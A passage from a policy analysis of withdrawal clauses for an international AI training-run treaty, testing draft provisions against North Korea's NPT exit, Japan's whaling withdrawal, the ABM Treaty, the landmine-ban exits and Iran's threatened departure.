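> No company or public body may carry out a refused run. This ban continues after withdrawal from the Agreement until the legislature repeals it. The head of government may ask the legislature to lift the ban for one run. The request shall include a signed finding on the danger, the evidence and the legal basis, and a committee with equal government and opposition membership shall examine any secret evidence. The legislature shall vote within five days, and if it does not, the ban stands. No other emergency power permits a refused run or protects those who take part in it. The regulator, either chamber of the legislature or a competing developer may ask a court to halt the run, and the court shall decide on an interim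 order within 72 hours. Knowingly carrying out a refused run, or supplying chips for it, is an offence, and a government order is no defence. Prosecutors may bring charges for up to 15 years afterwards, and competitors that obeyed the ban may claim damages.

The leader can meet the deadline only by winning the vote by Saturday. The vote would lift only the domestic ban, so A would still be breaking the treaty unless the treaty's emergency exception covered the run. Announcing withdrawal on Monday would not help, because the domestic ban would remain and the treaty's notice period would have barely begun.

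If the leader loses the vote, the quickest remaining option is to tell the company to start anyway and promise that nobody will prosecute. The company's directors would have to weigh that promise against 15 years of possible charges under later governments, and against damages that a pardon would not cover. A young laboratory with close friends in the government might take the risk. The cloud provider that owns the chips is more likely to refuse, because it has other customers and much more to lose.

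## Testing the design against North Korea's exit

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, first in 1993 and again in 2003, both times during a dispute with the body that inspected it. The case is a rough test of the clauses drafted for State A, though it involves only one country and a different technology.

### The inspection that North Korea refused

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), many reports held that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. North Korea then had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks members' nuclear material, but took more than six years.

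In May 1992 North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste, and the two did not match. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and had understated the total, but could not tell whether the undeclared amount came to grams or kilograms.

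Waste stored in two undeclared buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex might have settled the question. American satellite images showed the buildings, which North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. Inspectors briefly saw the visible part of one building in September 1992 and later learned that it also had an underground level. North Korea would not let them back. In correspondence reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it argued that the site was military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that a military site was not exempt from inspection if the agency had reason to think it relevant.

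On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond their routine visits. The IAEA's board backed him on 25 February and told him to report back within a month. (Fischer writes that the board gave North Korea three months, but the resolution contains no such deadline.)

North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving the inspectors. The United States and South Korea had resumed their joint military exercise, Team Spirit, and North Korea's supreme commander had declared a "state of semi-war". North Korea was in effect claiming an emergency exception, without naming any clause that allowed one. Blix replied the same day that the semi-war could not impede the safeguards agreement. Two days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

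### The first notice and the bargain that followed

The statement of 12 March gave two main reasons: the military exercise and the board's demand for an inspection. North Korea said it would not change its position until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's staff became impartial again. Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement would stay in force during the three-month notice period. North Korea still refused to admit the inspectors.

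On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of the agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit inspectors, but at China's insistence it did not mention sanctions.

The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended the "effectuation" of that withdrawal and accepted normal inspections at seven declared sites. It did not accept the special inspection, and over the next year it let inspectors do only limited work. It later argued, in a text in United Nations records (1994), that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended since 12 June 1993". The IAEA maintained that the agreement still bound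 North Korea.

In May 1994 North Korea hastily removed the fuel from its working reactor, which made it almost impossible to reconstruct how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The IAEA cut off non-medical technical assistance to North Korea on 10 June. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA but remained in the NPT. An AI treaty should make membership of the international body inseparable from membership of the treaty. Otherwise State A could try to leave only the body that refuses training runs.

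On 16 June the United States proposed increasingly severe UN sanctions. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and the talks he restarted produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994.

North Korea agreed to freeze its existing reactors and its plutonium plant, eventually dismantle them, and remain in the NPT. The United States agreed to organise a consortium to supply two modern power reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion, and to provide heavy fuel oil in the meantime. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until shortly before the key nuclear parts arrived. Fischer expected that to take at least five to seven years.

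American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have started, but Fischer observed that nobody seemed to have a credible alternative. The bargain kept the declared plutonium programme frozen for eight years, which was more than Resolution 825 achieved.

### The second notice

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium suspended the fuel oil deliveries from December. In a letter of 12 December, published as *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003), North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze and cited the loss of the oil.

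North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 the government declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT and said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* reproduces the statement.

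North Korea argued that it had never cancelled the 1993 notice, only paused its withdrawal for "as long as it deemed necessary". By its count, one day of the notice period remained, so it considered itself out of the treaty on 11 January 2003.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, objected at once that withdrawal takes three months. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that most observers agreed and expected the exit to take effect on 10 April.

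North Korea's reliance on its 1993 notice is open to stronger objections than the count of days. A notice must state the events behind it, and the 1993 notice could not have mentioned the events North Korea complained of in 2003, such as President Bush placing it in an "axis of evil". If the 1993 notice still counted, North Korea also had to rely on the reasons given in it, and one of those, the Team Spirit military exercise, was last held in 1993. North Korea had also promised in 1994 to remain in the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal one day from completion.

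North Korea's best evidence was the wording that American negotiators had accepted in June 1993. The two countries' joint statement described the withdrawal as suspended for as long as North Korea thought necessary. A clear statement that North Korea had revoked its notice would have left it with almost no argument ten years later, but the Americans may not have been able to get that wording with only one day left before the withdrawal took effect.

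*North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) gives some support to Joyner's view that a defective notice can still take effect. It treats the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving, so a state can break the promise and still leave.

The two sides were therefore arguing over 89 days. On 26 February, within that period, an American official said that North Korea had just restarted its reactor. Running the reactor without inspectors was a breach if North Korea was still in its notice period, and probably lawful if it had already left the treaty.

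### A status that nobody settled

The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003), the Council passed the report to experts on 19 February and met again on 9 April, the day before the three-month notice period ended. China, with Russian support, had just blocked a statement criticising North Korea, so the members only "expressed their concern". The United States had said in February that sanctions were "not an issue right now", and North Korea had warned that it would treat them as an act of war.

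No one ruled on whether North Korea had left. The IAEA, which is not a party to the NPT, considered that it had no standing to decide. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official records, could not agree. The treaty's members were also divided when they met in Geneva on 28 April. Kucia's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* reports that the chairman, László Molnár, took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that the meeting would not have to decide whether to display it. His successor did the same in 2004.

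Some governments took their own positions. Japan said it did not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. The members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, "noted" the withdrawal and dropped a draft call for North Korea to reverse it.

After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT. Demanding a retraction suggests that the exit was incomplete, while demanding a return suggests that North Korea had left. The Council avoided the question of whether North Korea had left by ordering it to act in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties. In May 2026 North Korea was still saying that the NPT did not bind it under any circumstances.

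The ambiguity had some diplomatic value, since states could condemn the exit without conceding that it was valid. It would be more of a problem under an AI treaty, because the international body would have to know whether A may still vote, buy chips as a member and read inspection reports on B's data centres.

### How long the responses took

| Step | After the 1993 notice | After the 2003 notice |
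|---|---|---|
| IAEA's board reports a breach to the Security Council | Day 20 | Day 33 |
| North Korea restarts its reactor | Already running | About day 47 |
| Council responds to the withdrawal | Day 60, with Resolution 825 | Day 89, with an expression of concern |
| North Korea suspends its withdrawal | Day 91 | Never |
| Council imposes sanctions over the nuclear programme | Never | Day 1,373, with Resolution 1718 |

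State A's calendar allowed 30 days for verification, 60 for a decision and 45 to carry it out. The IAEA acted about that quickly. The Security Council also took 60 days in 1993, but its decision did not require anyone to act. After North Korea's second notice, the Council took more than three years and nine months to impose sanctions, which came five days after the nuclear test. State A could have finished thirteen consecutive 100-day runs in that time.

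### What the exit cost and what it gained

North Korea had already lost the fuel oil when it left. It also lost any realistic chance of getting the two power reactors, which the consortium never finished. China may have added a brief penalty in March 2003, when it reportedly cut off oil for three days after a North Korean missile test. An unnamed Western diplomat told Reuters this was a warning, although China officially called the interruption unintentional. The UN sanctions of October 2006 came next, and the Security Council tightened them several times over the following decade.

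In return, North Korea got control of its plutonium. About 8,000 spent fuel rods were stored at Yongbyon. In March 2003, a group of former American officials estimated that the rods North Korea was apparently moving at the site held enough plutonium for five or six weapons.

Negotiations continued after North Korea's withdrawal. In September 2005, during talks with five other countries, it agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In February 2007, four months after its first nuclear test, it agreed to shut down Yongbyon, and inspectors confirmed the shutdown that July. But it had the seals removed from the plutonium plant in September 2008 and ended all cooperation with the IAEA in April 2009.

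North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that by January 2025 the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

### Why nothing deterred it

One explanation is that the penalties were too weak. The Council had not imposed sanctions after North Korea's first notice, and North Korea could reasonably expect China to block them again. The best evidence that a stronger threat might have worked comes from June 1994, when the United States proposed sanctions and had plans to bomb Yongbyon. North Korea agreed to a freeze four months later. But the Americans were also offering reactors, oil and progress towards diplomatic relations, so it is hard to tell how much the threats contributed.

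Another explanation is that North Korea had already suffered most of the penalty. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), said the country had joined the NPT to remove the American nuclear threat and to help solve its energy problem. Once the oil stopped, membership did little for either aim. North Korea left eight weeks after the decision to suspend the oil and said it might return if the United States resumed deliveries, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003).

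This fits the timing of the exit well, but not the uranium programme. If the American account was right, North Korea had been cheating while the oil was still arriving. The consortium could hardly keep rewarding it after that. But suppose other states can impose penalties totalling 60 units, and they use 50 to punish a violation. They then have only 10 left to punish the violator for leaving the treaty.

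North Korea may also have wanted nuclear weapons more than it feared any penalty. On 6 April 2003, during the American invasion of Iraq, its foreign ministry declared that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent an attack, and that even a non-aggression treaty would not. Du Preez and Potter noted at the time that the phrase might refer to the artillery aimed at Seoul. They could not tell whether North Korea wanted nuclear weapons or a better deal.

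The arsenal North Korea has built since leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that it wanted the weapons. But the freeze from 1994 to 2002 suggests that it was once willing to give up at least its plutonium programme in a deal. Its position may have hardened after George W. Bush took office and again after the invasion of Iraq. Nobody can say that it would have left regardless of the penalty, because nobody tried the harshest penalties beforehand.

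Losing the oil probably best explains why North Korea left when it did, and fear of attack probably best explains why it never came back. The weak response gave it little reason to reconsider. For State A, the drafters can agree on penalties in advance and hold some back for an actual exit. If A's government wants the model more than it wants to avoid any penalty, the drafters have to keep that government from having the chips.

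### How the draft clauses would have fared

| Draft rule | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| A panel judges the event behind a withdrawal, and the international body's own decisions are not a ground | The 1993 notice would have had no legal effect, but North Korea could still have refused inspectors |
| A new notice after a revoked one starts a new period | Little, because North Korea said that it had suspended its notice |
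| Inspections continue after notice | Nothing in 1993, when Blix insisted on the same duty and North Korea ignored it |
| A standstill starts on the day of notice | Nothing in 2003, because the inspectors had left ten days earlier |

A strict withdrawal clause would have let everyone call North Korea a member in breach. Japan treated it as a member anyway, with no visible effect on its behavior. The clause might have made sanctions easier to justify, but China and Russia objected to Security Council pressure because they thought it would obstruct talks. A clearer treaty text would not have answered that objection.

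The remaining rules have gaps that the drafters can close. The following additions use placeholder numbers again:

> A Party that suspends or postpones its withdrawal has revoked its notice. If a Party denies inspectors access to a declared cluster for more than 72 hours, it has from that moment all the duties of a Party that has given notice. The standing panel shall decide within 30 days any dispute about whether a Party has left. Until it decides, that Party keeps the duties of a member but may not vote or receive confidential information about other Parties.

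The 72-hour rule would have applied by about the end of December 2002, before North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The rule would not have brought the inspectors back, but the other members could have started their response without waiting for a formal notice.

### What carries over to AI

State A would be much harder to punish than North Korea, a poor and isolated state that needed China and Russia to shield it in the Security Council. A could probably veto sanctions itself, and other members may depend on its market or technology. But A has far more trade and investment to lose, so North Korea's willingness to live under sanctions is weak evidence about how A would behave.

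The IAEA's inspectors had found discrepancies eight months before the first notice, so its board had a breach to report almost immediately. An AI body might lack that advantage, because A could have a clean record until it starts the refused run. The others would then have to establish the breach while the training was under way.

The other members would probably have some warning, however. North Korea gave notice 31 days after Blix requested the special inspection and 15 days after the board supported him. If A leaves, it will most likely do so soon after a refusal, so the other members should start preparing on the day the body refuses the run.

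The difference in speed is the most serious problem. North Korea's first nuclear test came almost four years after its second notice. It may have had a weapon earlier, since Secretary of State Colin Powell said in February 2003 that he thought it had one or two. But building an arsenal took years, which left time for failed resolutions and several rounds of talks. Negotiators dealing with A would have about 100 days, and if they failed, A would have the model it wanted.

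The spent fuel is a closer parallel. The Agreed Framework left the rods in North Korea under seals and cameras, to be disposed of later. This worked as long as North Korea wanted the bargain. Once it cut the seals, it could get the material for several weapons from the rods, and the Council was still consulting experts when the reactor restarted. If A's treaty lets it keep a frontier cluster at home under seal, A can break the seal in an afternoon and begin its 100 days.

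## Testing the design against other exits and threats to leave

North Korea was poor, isolated and already in breach of its inspection agreement when it left the NPT. State A would probably be none of these, so the draft clauses also need testing against exits by richer states with better compliance records. The closest parallel to a refused training run comes from whaling.

### Japan and the Whaling Commission

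The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 convention. In 1982 it agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling, and changing that rule takes three-quarters of the votes. Japan kept whaling under an exemption for scientific research.

In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow commercial hunts of abundant species and make later rule changes easier to pass. The members voted it down on 14 September by 41 to 27, with two abstentions. DW's *Japan withdraws from International Whaling Commission* (2018) reports that people expected Japan to leave as a result. According to EIA's *Japan's decision to quit the International Whaling Commission is officially confirmed* (2019), Japan's notice of withdrawal was dated 26 December and took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan kept its membership and vote until then. It resumed commercial whaling on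 1 July, 290 days after the vote on its proposal.

The convention lets a member leave only on 30 June, with notice given by 1 January of the same year. If Japan had waited another week to give notice, it would have been bound until June 2020. An AI treaty should avoid a fixed exit date, which would make the notice period vary from six to eighteen months depending on when the refusal came, and might lead a government to rush its notice to meet the deadline.

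Japan accepted limits after leaving the International Whaling Commission. It hunts only in its own territorial waters and exclusive economic zone, and it gave up the Antarctic hunt, as VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission* reports. It also promised to calculate its quotas using the Commission's method. The quota for 2020, the first full year, was 383 whales, while its research programmes had allowed about 637 a year. In 2024 it added fin whales, a larger species, to the hunt.

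Japan faced mainly diplomatic consequences for leaving the International Whaling Commission. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) said Australia was "extremely disappointed", and Britain joined the international condemnation, according to Defra's *Japan's decision to leave the IWC* (2018). But Japan had stopped killing whales in the Antarctic, the practice that angered Australia most.

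Japan may have wanted to stop its Antarctic hunt anyway. Experts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* said leaving let Japan save the money it spent on the hunt while looking tough on whaling. A Japanese campaign group, the Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), also counted refurbishment costs among the government's real reasons. Japan's restraint is therefore weak evidence that a state that leaves a treaty over a refusal will still respect the treaty's purpose.

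When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it met every requirement that the loose withdrawal clause would place on State A. Under the strict clause it could not have left at all, because a refusal is not a ground for withdrawal. It is hard to see what keeping Japan in would have gained. Japan had already been trying to change the Commission's rules for decades, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, write that it left only after many failed attempts at negotiation. The other members lost little from its departure, and it killed fewer whales afterward. State A's departure would be worse for the other members, since they would face a model that they had refused to allow.

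The Commission's history also shows a gap in the draft clauses. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation, a formal statement that it did not accept the moratorium. The Commission readmitted it after a close vote. Under similar rules, A could leave, train its model, and rejoin while reserving the right to keep the model. The AI treaty should bar reservations by returning states and require them to submit any model they trained while away for licensing.

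### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is the best precedent for A if A is a great power, because the United States was a superpower and had a clean legal exit. It gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001. In its formal note, the United States said that states and non-state groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were willing to attack it, and that several states were developing long-range missiles.

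The Bush administration complied with the treaty until the US withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In October 2001, it postponed some missile-defence tests that might have violated the treaty. Work on an interceptor site in Alaska began two days after the withdrawal took effect.

President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia had thousands of warheads, and the planned defences could stop only a few. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a new arms treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. Bunn and Timerbaev regard the treaty as part of what Russia received in return for its acquiescence.

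The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. This looked like a small loss because START II had never entered into force. In March 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and said Russia had built them because of the American withdrawal. He may have been using the withdrawal as an excuse for an older programme. If he was telling the truth, the main penalty for leaving came about sixteen years after the United States gave notice, under a different American president.

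A penalty that far in the future would hardly deter A's leader. But B would probably not respond to A as mildly as Russia did to the United States. Russia could wait because its existing weapons still worked against the new defences. B might think A's model would give A a lasting advantage, and would then have to act during the training run or soon afterwards.

### The landmine ban

Each of those two states withdrew on its own. In 2025, by contrast, five members of the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, gave notice of withdrawal within eight weeks of one another. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty.

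The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, has an unusually strict exit clause. A state must explain its reasons in full and give six months' notice. If it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The convention also prohibits reservations, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving in March because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. All five legislatures approved the exits by large majorities, with Finland's voting 157 to 18. Parliamentary consent, one of the domestic locks proposed for A, therefore did little to prevent withdrawal. That may be the right result, since the danger was real and public,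 and a lock should allow withdrawal in such a case.

The mine exits may not be a case of contagion, though they resemble one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one state's exit does not usually prompt others, although a powerful state's exit makes further exits more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. The two scholars also note that several states sometimes leave at about the same time because they share a grievance. This explanation fits the mine exits better, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine frightened all five governments and their coordination mostly affected the timing.

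Withdrawals from an AI treaty would be less friendly than those from the mine-ban treaty. Poland was safer if Lithuania could lay mines too, so each departure helped the others. If state A leaves an AI treaty to train a frontier model, state B is likely to follow out of fear. Under the whaling convention, when one member gives notice, any other member has a month after receiving a copy to give notice as well, and both leave on the same day. The same rule in an AI treaty would stop A from using the notice period to get ahead of a law-abiding B. It would also make a double exit easier, though A might be less inclined to give notice if it knew that B could leave at the same moment.

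Ukraine tested the rule on war. It had been a member since 2006, and the clause barred it from completing a withdrawal while Russia was attacking it. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025. The government argued that nobody could have foreseen such a war when Ukraine joined. In July it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, which in practice amounted to an immediate exit. Several other members objected that the convention does not allow suspension, least of all in wartime. In November 2024, while the convention still plainly applied to Ukraine, the United States had approved sending it anti-personnel mines.

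An exit clause that blocks a state when it most wants to leave may therefore lead it to a legal argument the drafters did not plan for. Drafters who omit an emergency exception from an AI treaty should state that no party may suspend the treaty on its own. This rule would not have stopped Ukraine, but it would make clear to the other parties that such a suspension is a breach.

| State | Notice given | Exit took effect | What waiting cost |
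|---|---|---|---|
| United States (ABM Treaty) | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Little, since the first interceptor was still two years away |
| Japan (whaling) | 26 December 2018 | 30 June 2019 | Six more months without a commercial hunt |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (landmines) | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Some risk, reduced by NATO's protection |
| Finland (landmines) | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Some risk, reduced by NATO's protection |
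| Poland (landmines) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Some risk, reduced by NATO's protection |
| Ukraine (landmines) | Suspension announced in July 2025 | Not possible during the war | A weapon it wanted at once |

The states that served their notice periods were in a position to wait, but Ukraine was not and did not. A will claim that, like Ukraine, it cannot wait, so the record of orderly exits is weak evidence of whether A would wait the full 180 days.

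### Iran's threat to leave

Iran is still a member of the NPT, but its politicians have made increasingly serious threats to leave since other states began bombing its nuclear sites. The case is unusual because those states used force before any withdrawal.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, after a long investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, but later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, though not into the bombed ones.

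A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026 with joint Israeli and American attacks, which again hit nuclear facilities. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. They had allowed 60 days for a final agreement, but had not reached one when that period ended on 17 August.

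On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. The article dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but that month the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and admit inspectors. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

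The IAEA board took 454 days after its finding against Iran to report the case to the Security Council. In 1993 it made its finding against North Korea and reported it on the same day. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times the board postponed the Iran report. An international body may therefore delay for more than a year even after the facts are established. An AI treaty should make the report automatic once the panel finds a breach.

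Iran's debate about leaving moved quickly after the vote:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Iran's atomic energy chief says that leaving the NPT "is not on the agenda" |
| 19 September 2026 | Mohsen Rezaei, the country's top security official, says the decision depends on American behaviour |
| 20 September | Press TV reports that a withdrawal bill has gone to parliament's Presiding Board |
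| 29 September | A deputy speaker says parliament will consider withdrawal |
| October | A parliamentary spokesman says that ten withdrawal proposals are under review |
| 12 November | The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, calls for a discussion of withdrawal |
| 23 November | The foreign ministry says nobody has told it of a decision to leave |

Iran International's *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* provides the early baseline, and Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports the bill. Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad appears in Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* covers the Assembly's call and says there was no information that Iran had sent formal notice.

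In November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that parliament was ready to pass a law by urgent procedure as soon as the state decided to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Vesti Kavkaza. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, then said Iran remained a party and was fulfilling its obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency would dispute that Iran was fulfilling them. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) adds that Mohsen Rezaei had said Iran might leave if the attacks resumed.

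In Azizi's remark, the legislature speeds up withdrawal, whereas a domestic lock is usually expected to slow it. Drafting an exit law in advance shortens the time between a decision to leave and the notice, so other members of an AI treaty should watch for withdrawal bills that have already been drafted.

### What the attacks on Iran show

One reading is that force shows what states risk by leaving. Iran has been through two wars and still has not given notice of withdrawal, as one would expect if its leaders thought leaving would bring a third. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues for staying on roughly these grounds in an article translated in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. If Iran left and set out to build a bomb, he writes, it could become more exposed to attack before it had a credible deterrent. Even several warheads would not be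 enough without missiles and command systems that could survive a first strike.

Others conclude that membership does not protect a state from attack. In September 2025, Hossein Shariatmadari responded in the newspaper Kayhan to the warning that leaving would invite an attack. According to Iran International, he asked, "did they not attack our nuclear facilities while we were in the NPT?" Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) likewise presents the calls to leave as a result of the attacks. Mousavian rejects the conclusion but sets out the evidence for it. Iran had far more inspections than most states, and the Security Council neither condemned the 2025 strikes nor acted against the attackers. North Korea left, built weapons and has not been bombed since.

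The two readings can both be right, because a threat of attack deters Iran from leaving only to the extent that leaving makes an attack more likely. Suppose Iran's leaders see a 60 per cent chance of attack if they leave. Leaving adds 50 percentage points to the risk if they see a 10 per cent chance of attack when they stay, but only 10 points if they see a 50 per cent chance. The bombing may well have raised both the risk of leaving and the risk of staying, and it deters Iran from leaving only if it raised the risk of leaving by more.

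One fair objection to Shariatmadari is that the board had found Iran in non-compliance the day before the bombing, so the attack is weak evidence of what happens to a member in good standing. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an openly hostile editorial, calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". But Israel is not a party to the NPT, and the United Nations had not authorised the strikes, so other governments could not be sure that the strikes would have stopped if Iran had opened every building to inspectors.

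It is also unclear how serious Iran's threats to leave are. Kwong (2025), in *Bargaining Short of the Bomb*, described the threat in April 2025, before the first strikes, as possibly one of Iran's strongest remaining sources of leverage. A state can keep using that threat only while it remains in the treaty, which gives it a reason to stay. Мельникова (2026), in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, reports that Russia and China, both friendly to Iran, do not support an exit. Any of these reasons could explain why Iran is still a member, so its continued membership does not prove that force deters withdrawal.

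The bombing also left the IAEA unable to determine how much highly enriched uranium Iran has. Before June 2025 it could measure the stock, which it put at 440.9 kilograms, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It now believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it doesn't know how much survived in total. In November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna claimed that inspectors' information could help someone target its facilities. If other states bombed A's cluster, they might also lose their inspectors and not know whether A had copied the model first. Two terabytes of data would be easier to get out before an attack than uranium.

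The strict withdrawal clause drafted for State A has nothing to say about any of this. It allows a state to leave because a rival is training a model, but not because a fellow member has bombed its data centre. Iran would have a far better case under the NPT's standard formula than North Korea did, since an attack on inspected nuclear sites is plainly an event related to the treaty's subject. An AI treaty could add the following:

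> No Party shall attack a declared cluster, or help another State to attack it, while inspectors have full access and the standing panel has found no breach. A Party whose cluster is attacked in violation of this Article may withdraw on 30 days' notice. A Party that the panel has found in breach may not rely on this Article. Inspectors shall not give any government more information about a cluster than the panel needs to decide whether a breach has occurred.

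This would lower the risk of staying but not of leaving, so the threat of force would give states a reason to comply. But the promise binds only members. A non-member in Israel's position could still attack, and the attacked state would want the right to leave in that case too. If drafters granted that right, members would probably suspect that some outside attacks had a member's help.

### What the large studies count

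Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so a broader count is useful. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from roughly 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. He concluded that states regularly withdraw from treaties, though far less often than they join them.

How rare exits are depends on what counts as one. A narrower count of UN treaty records for 1945 to 2010 gives 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications, or fewer than one exit per hundred ratifications. Broader counts include some routine exits. For example, a state that ratifies a newer labour convention often leaves the older one automatically. Both kinds of count give a fisheries agreement the same weight as a nuclear treaty, so neither gives a useful probability that A will leave.

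Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied organisations rather than treaties. They searched news databases for reports of exits, then checked archives and other sources. Their data cover 198 countries and 534 organisations, each with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits since 1914. About 80 per cent were voluntary, and the rest were forced suspensions. They counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no increase in recent years.

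An AI treaty with its own international body would fit their definition, but the ABM Treaty would not. The method may also miss quiet exits, especially early ones by small states that newspapers ignored.

States were more likely to leave if they were dissatisfied with the organisation, if their preferences had moved away from the other members', or if they were losing power relative to others. A declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has less reason than a rising state to wait for a better bargain. State A fits this pattern closely. It has just lost an argument with the body, the other members disagree with it about the risk, and it says its lead is disappearing.

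They found no systematic link between withdrawal and either populism or how much authority an organisation has. But political scientists disagree about authority, and some find that states, especially democracies, leave more often when an organisation has more of it. A body that could stop the world's most valuable industrial projects would have more authority than almost any organisation in either sample, so the null result offers drafters little reassurance.

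By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won lower costs and withdrew the notice before the waiting period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take such cases as evidence that withdrawal is usually a way of bargaining.

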